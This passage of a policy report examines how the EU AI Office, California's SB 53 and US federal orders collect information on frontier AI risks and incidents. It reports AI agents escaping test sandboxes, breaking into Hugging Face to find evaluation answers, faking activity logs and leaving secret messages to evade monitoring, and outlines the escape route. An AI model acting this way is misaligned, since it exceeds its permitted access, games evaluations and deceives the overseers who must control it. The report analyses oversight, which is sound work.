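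Continuous monitoring presents fewer technical problems than legal ones. The implementing regulation allows a provider's systems to send information directly to the Commission's in real or near real time, and the Commission decides the method and duration. If the legal basis were sound, the AI Office could receive continuous data instead of an annual letter. It would still have trouble publishing the results, because the Act protects trade secrets and, in formal proceedings, the Commission must not disclose confidential information unless it finds an overriding interest in doing so. Article 91 also gives outside researchers no right to the answers, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for data from large online platforms.

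### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office used the power within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The account on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right if Borak's report is accurate. That day was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* mentions a LinkedIn post that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen published that weekend, so Mondaq probably gives the date the requests became official news. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September without naming the recipients.

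Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models already on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen described these requests to the scientific panel on 9 October, and that one topic was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

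The remaining requests concerned training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, they went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. But according to Borak and AFP, "more than 30" companies received requests of either kind, and the October report in The New Indian Express gives a total of over 30 requests. It is therefore uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about security.

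The AI Office put its copyright questions to companies that had not cooperated, which is sensible enforcement but tells it little about the companies that had. The copyright questions are still more likely than the security questions to produce something the public can read, because the Act obliges each company to publish its training summary but does not require them to publish their security answers.

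In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen recalls asking companies how they monitored a model once it was on the market. This question seems to have been narrower than the one a monitoring body would ask, because a company can answer it by describing its staff, software and procedures without giving any figures on what people do with the model. The answer would still be useful, since officials need to know what a company records before they can ask for the records.

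Every company had answered the security questions by 9 November, according to Virkkunen. This is good evidence that the power works at a basic level, particularly compared with the spring, when the Commission could not say whether it would see a model that interested it. However, receiving answers from every company does not show that the answers were good. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, argued in October that the rules had already forced companies to supply information, but declined to give details.

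### The follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar disclosure by Google in September. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

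Accounts differ on when the Commission acted next. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the AI Office sent formal requests after finding the documents the companies had voluntarily handed over insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also places the contact in October. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on Friday, 6 November.

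The simplest explanation is that there were two rounds of requests. The letters of 6 November cannot be the requests that Euronews described more than three weeks earlier, and Virkkunen called the letters "more questions". KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November, but it is a minor source and no other account confirms the date of the replies. Euronews may instead have been describing the security requests of late August, which Virkkunen was discussing in speeches that same week. In that case, Bloomberg's unnamed sources were wrong about the month or were referring to less formal contact.

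The November questions are the closest the AI Office has come to collecting monitoring data. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. When asked, she said OpenAI and Anthropic had filed the reports the law requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

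Her statement does not show that either company hid anything. She said that other companies had also had incidents, and Punto Informatico reports that her speech to the scientific panel in October mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The cases that officials in Brussels read about in the newspapers may have been theirs. She also suggested another explanation, that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A fine for incomplete information can't make a company report an incident it has not noticed, so the number of reported incidents would depend on how well each company watches its systems, and the most careful company could easily report the most.

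Asking two companies about the same events gives the AI Office some chance to compare their answers. But it asked only after the incidents had become widely known, and it cannot tell from two companies' lists of incidents whether such events are becoming more common across the industry.

On 4 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek notes that neither company had received a penalty.

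### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies may have a strong objection, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts tests out of the AI Office's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also argue that current rules don't apply to the research, testing or development phase, even though they want the gap closed.

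The Commission rejects this. Regnier told journalists that it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. Another official, however, told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, giving the Hugging Face case as an example. In both accounts, the effect on the EU brings the incident under the law, which would explain why the Commission asked the companies which incidents had happened in Europe.

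The text of the Act offers both sides some support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as something a provider does deliberately, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data about how a system performs. A test that reaches a real company's computers by accident doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

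Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was tested. It covers work done before a model goes on the market, so its wording would not protect a test of a model already on sale. The case for exemption would be strongest for a model the company had never released. The Commission needs facts from the company to tell these cases apart, which is an argument for letting it ask even if the answer might show that the Act doesn't apply. A company could reply that a power to assess compliance does not extend to activities that no rule covers.

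OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the questions, so no court has had to rule on the exemption. Punto Informatico reports that both have signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which they promise to report safety incidents and take corrective action. The exemption matters beyond these two cases because a developer's most capable systems may spend months in internal use before release. If a court read it broadly, the AI Office could be limited to whatever information companies chose to share about that period. Even the Commission's own interpretation would not help much with ordinary internal use, because it applies only when something goes wrong and affects the EU.

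### Staff and expertise

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. Virkkunen gave a total of more than 140 in June, while The New Indian Express reported about 125 in October. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and AP reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The two smaller figures may describe the same team. The October total may be lower because staff were counted differently or because the Commission had announced posts that it had not yet filled.

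Benifei thinks the AI Office has nowhere near enough staff, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agrees that it needs far more people and technical expertise. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members serve in a personal capacity and most have other jobs.

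Sending a request takes much less work than checking the reply. If the AI Office asked 30 providers for ten figures each quarter, it would receive 1,200 figures a year, and someone would have to check that the providers had defined them the same way. The officials best able to do this are probably the ones who would also investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

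## California's 2025 frontier AI transparency law

The European Commission learned about the summer's incidents partly by asking companies. A year earlier, California had passed a law specifying in advance what developers must publish and what they must report to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

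The Act was a compromise after Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the working group that Newsom convened after the veto supplied the basis for SB 53. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the state's Attorney General. Legislators dropped the audits and had the incident reports sent to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead.

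### Who must disclose what

The Act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Shortly after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

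| Information | Who must provide it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always on the company's website; reviewed at least once a year, with material changes published within 30 days | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before release | Everyone, apart from redactions |
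| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES and the officials it chooses to inform |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |

The safety framework must explain how a company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the Act with weak rules, but it must follow the rules it publishes.

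The report on each new model covers basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can include this information in the "system cards" that many already publish. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the missing text for five years. The duty to report begins only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model used only within the company needs no report.

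A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to collect. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the AI Office can fine a provider 3% or more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

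The definition of a reportable incident depends partly on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, a developer will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

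- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

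A "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

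Press accounts have simplified these definitions, sometimes wrongly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) puts the catastrophic threshold at 50 or more deaths, but the Act sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also limits reporting to deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but a developer must report qualifying deception even if it harms no one, so the deception clause is the only one that can cover a near miss.

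The single-incident rule can exclude large losses that are spread across separate incidents. If autonomous models carried out ten unconnected thefts of $200 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would reach the $1 billion threshold. Cal OES would have no right to be told about any theft that did not meet another part of the definition.

### The path of an incident report

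Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that a coding agent it uses internally has been altering its own activity logs to escape monitoring, and concludes that this materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has until 16 March to report the incident to Cal OES. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit such reports.

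The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The Act does not list the model's name, the number of people affected, or how many hours the agent had run without trouble. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES might not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

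Cal OES must review the developer's report, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass the developer's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The list omits universities, other states and foreign regulators such as the AI Office. The Act also exempts the report from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain it through a public-records request.

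The Act requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public may eventually learn something from these summaries. The Los Angeles Times expected them to be published, but the Act does not expressly require this. The duty applies "beginning January 1, 2027", which makes its start clearer than any deadline. By contrast, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the Act's definitions "on or before" that date.

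The agent that altered its logs in March 2027 might not appear in a summary until 2028. Even then, Cal OES may have to omit most of the useful details, because they could identify one of the few companies covered. The summary also doesn't have to include figures on how much people use the models, and without them readers couldn't calculate an incident rate.

Access to summaries of internal-use risk is even more restricted. They are also exempt from public-records requests, but the Act does not expressly allow Cal OES to pass them on, and the annual summary does not have to cover them. California may now have better information on internal use than most governments, but only a few state officials can read it.

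### Whether Cal OES can demand more

The Act gives Cal OES no power to demand further information, inspect a model or question a company's staff. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Cal OES could probably add questions to its reporting form, since the four required items appear to be a minimum, but it is unclear whether developers would have to answer the added questions. Developers must keep the text they redact for five years, but the Act sets out no procedure for Cal OES to obtain it.

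This leaves Cal OES in a weaker position than the AI Office, which can follow an inadequate answer with another binding question. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

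The Act strengthens protection for whistleblowers, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Cal OES, which receives companies' reports, is not on that list, so it may not receive an employee's objection to one. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

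### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting threshold

The Act's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack began during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models found a flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with the help of stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the evaluation.

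Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing in Sacramento that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Snow's position is well supported for most of the definition, since the accounts of the attack describe no deaths or injuries and no losses close to $1 billion. It is weaker on the deception clause. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit research group, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The Act's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills, although KQED reports that the Act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

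The case against reporting therefore seems to depend on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act provides no method for measuring such an increase, and the developer is the first to judge it. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why the deception clause did not apply.

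Public knowledge of the attack comes largely from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published an account and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. But Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An official with the power to demand records could have asked about both.

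According to Mission Local, the Act also did not cover Anthropic's incidents, similar ones at Meta, or the takeover of a German website in May. In September, Reuters linked the takeover to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had not disclosed it. KQED contrasts this gap with California's data-breach law, which requires companies to disclose that they have been hacked. Companies have no comparable duty to tell the public when their AI hacks someone else.

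There is no public count of the incident reports Cal OES has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act. If the first annual summary lists no incidents, readers will have trouble telling whether no serious incidents happened, companies failed to notice them, or companies decided that they didn't qualify for reporting.

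### Allegations and action by the Attorney General

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without safeguards that the framework promised for such models. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this model could not. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published documents but could not examine the evidence behind that belief. The Attorney General would be better placed to examine it.

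Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. Around the end of that month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. SB 53 contains no subpoena power, so Bonta must have relied on other state law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information and had already notified affected organisations and published its findings.

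On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts do not describe a claim for penalties under SB 53. Such a claim for failure to report would be hard to win because Cal OES had said that no report was due.

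According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He also complained that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the others, according to Lecher's (2026) *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand its models' behaviour, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

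No court has yet tested these allegations, and the total of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of "incident". But if the figure is even roughly right, a law meant to inform the state about dangerous AI behaviour has a reporting threshold far above most of the behaviour that worries its attorney general. The subpoena let California ask for the missing details, but only from one company and only after an attack that had already made headlines.

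### SB 53 as an instrument of monitoring

The Legislature intended the Act to produce evidence as well as compliance. Its findings state that incident reporting allows monitoring of AI's effects after release. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise describes disclosure as a source of information needed for future AI policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that SB 53 can ease the shortage of evidence by making companies disclose the reasons behind their safety practices and letting governments verify them. One of the report's contributors has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI.

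The Act produces evidence about only a narrow part of AI's effects on society. A model report lists a product's intended uses, but not how people use it. The Act requires no figures on users, jobs or energy consumption, and it leaves out most ordinary harms. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusions and the person dies, the developer would have to report the death only if it resulted from "loss of control", a term the Act doesn't define. A company could argue that the chatbot was working as designed, so no control was lost.

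The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill on related grounds. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it complained that companies would spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". The attacks of 2026 have weakened the objection that the risks are hypothetical, since autonomous cyberattacks have now occurred. The bill did leave a gap on demonstrable harms, although the association wanted a lighter burden on companies, not compulsory statistics on everyday harm.

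A high threshold helps a small office avoid missing a serious warning among thousands of minor reports, and Ziosi and colleagues identify how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make. But if the threshold excludes nearly every event, a monitoring body cannot tell whether less serious incidents are becoming more common, which is what it would most want to know before a catastrophe. Quarterly totals of attempted escapes from test environments, reported without much detail, would show such a trend with modest effort.

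### Proposals to widen reporting

In August, OpenAI itself called on California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to CalMatters, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes, including wider reporting that would cover what his order called "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also be able to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Two laws Newsom signed this year prepare for such checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations,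 and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, neither law requires developers to use these organisations or auditors.

The recommendations would need new legislation to change what companies must report. Independent testing would address ARI's objection about verification, and broader reporting would probably cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. Neither would give California much information about work, wellbeing or everyday use.

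### New York and Illinois

Two other states have built on California's approach. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Registration gives officials a list of the companies that should report, so a missing report is easier to notice. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor who returned every year could check a company's claims and notice changes between visits, both of which are difficult for Cal OES. Both laws are still similar to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. This approach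 leaves the broader social effects of AI largely unmeasured.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI, and Bonta's office says it has opposed three such attempts. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz pledged to revive a ban on state AI rules after the Senate rejected it in July 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes as a threat to SB 53. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Wiener thinks his law would make a good national standard and calls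 it absurd for Washington to tell states not to act while doing nothing itself. Congress could still override SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law. Even without an override, California could lose incident reports, because Cal OES may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to the state.

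## The US federal order to report large training runs, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nearly two years before California passed SB 53. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require AI developers to report information about the largest models and the computing clusters that could train them. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on the day he returned to office.

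### What companies had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to begin. It covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could do well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report on:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against attack;
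- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any test results they had on biological weapons, attacks on software, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

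Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order used computing power to decide who had to report, because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

| Threshold | What it applied to | What a report could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations in total | The training of any model | Who was building models larger than almost any then in use, and how they secured and tested them |
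| More than 10^23 operations in total | Models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA | Specialised models that could be dangerous at a much smaller size |
| 10^20 operations per second | Clusters in a single data centre with a fast internal network | Who had the hardware to train a very large model, even before training began |

California later chose the same 10^26 threshold for SB 53. A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs fall short of that maximum, but at 40% of it the job would take 29 days. Officials could therefore learn from a cluster report that its owner was able to train a reportable model in about a month.

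Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that would require US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Officials could have compared these reports with the developers' own accounts.

### The 2024 survey and the quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that surveys defence-related industries, met the 90-day deadline. According to its later notice in the Federal Register (2024), it issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The notice describes the answers as responsive to section 4.2, but gives no breakdown. The survey may have missed owners of large clusters who were not building models, since the bureau chose companies based on their existing or planned models.

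The notice, published more than seven months after the survey, did not say how many companies had replied or how many training runs they planned, and it gave no other totals, though it was an obvious place for them. It is unclear whether officials ever prepared aggregate figures for publication. The nearest thing to a statistic was the bureau's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

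The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the survey, forbids officials to disclose such answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Bureau staff presumably read the answers. Other agencies may have too, since the order required reports to "the Federal Government" and the bureau often runs surveys at the request of the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA.

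In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports. It said in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), that the aim was to assess "defense-relevant capabilities".

A company planning to start a training run above the threshold in August 2025 would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, because each notice covered plans for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still uncertain. If it had no further activity to report after the run, it would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

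The questions had to cover the order's topics, but they could also cover anything else about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. The rule therefore combined a standing report with an information request. Officials would have known from the regular notice when to ask, and they could have used the binding questions to follow up on a poor answer, which Cal OES can't do under SB 53.

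The bureau expected the reports to take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a modest burden for what the bureau called "well-resourced technology companies".

The thresholds drew more criticism. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing power to decide who must report. The bureau acknowledged that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the first reports would have contained little about the AI that people were using in 2024. However, they would have recorded almost from the start how quickly companies crossed the threshold.

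### Whether a defence law could support the order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It allows him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to inspect records and premises, and to take sworn testimony. These powers to obtain information go well beyond any in SB 53.

Critics questioned whether the order's legal basis suited its purpose. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order was driven by worries about harms to society, including discrimination and job displacement, but based its reporting duties on a Cold War law about national defence. The objection is that a power to find out whether industry can supply the army should not be used to supervise a general commercial product merely because the army might also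 use it.

The government had a good reply in the text of the Act, which expressly authorises it to obtain information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence, and defines national defence to include homeland security. The bureau argued that makers of weapons, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so officials needed to know who could build the models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether an adversary could turn them against the country.

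This argument is convincing for hardware, training plans and the protection of weights, since the government might ask a maker of aircraft engines for similar information. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can influence events or copy itself, because these concern the danger of a product more than the country's capacity to make it. The bureau answered that the defence industry must prepare for hostile use. Trump revoked the order before the dispute was resolved.

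Even on the government's reading, the Act limits data collection to national defence purposes, which makes it poorly suited to monitoring society. The bureau's industry surveys usually ask about employment, finances, research and investment, so it could probably have asked how many people a developer employed, or perhaps how much of the developer's research AI was doing. It would have struggled to show that national defence required data on how many users sought medical advice.

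### What ended with the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bureau's proposal had cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority, and the public comment period had closed three months earlier. Trump did not need Congress to end the reporting mandate. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a president could order a similar survey again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

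The bureau is known to have carried out only one survey. If it had asked the same questions every quarter from January 2024, it would have had four or five sets of answers by the time the order was revoked, enough to show whether companies were planning larger training runs and whether their security was keeping pace. A later government could ask companies to reconstruct the missing figures, but the answers would depend on what records they had kept and whether the new definitions matched the old ones. Outsiders couldn't continue the work because the bureau had given them no baseline.

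A monitoring body that relies on an executive order should treat each data collection as possibly its last. It could publish early, even if confidentiality limits it to a range such as "five to ten companies plan a run above the threshold". A statute such as SB 53 protects a continuing data series better, because no executive order can repeal it.

### Voluntary access and the White House accord

Federal officials could still see some models by agreement. NIST had arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not make the tests public or include every frontier company. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now handles NIST's testing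 work. Officials can discover dangerous abilities through access to a finished model, but they cannot learn from it what a company plans to train next or where its computing clusters are.

On 2 June 2026, less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seeks some of the same visibility. It invites developers to give the government 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners receive it. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline had proposed 90 days. The final order explicitly rules out licensing. In August, officials met the leading developers at the White House to settle how federal oversight would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller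 AI companies.

Participation under the 2026 order was voluntary, but the government had other ways to apply pressure. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Cooperation under the order is therefore weak evidence for voluntary sharing, as is OpenAI's offer to the European Commission in the spring.

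On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee at each company would receive the findings and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

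Under the clauses in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors' reports go to that committee, not to the government or the public. The accord also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies' results might not be comparable even if published.

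*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The deadline makes the promise look more like an obligation, but a monitoring body would still have no documents to review.

### Reporting bills in Congress

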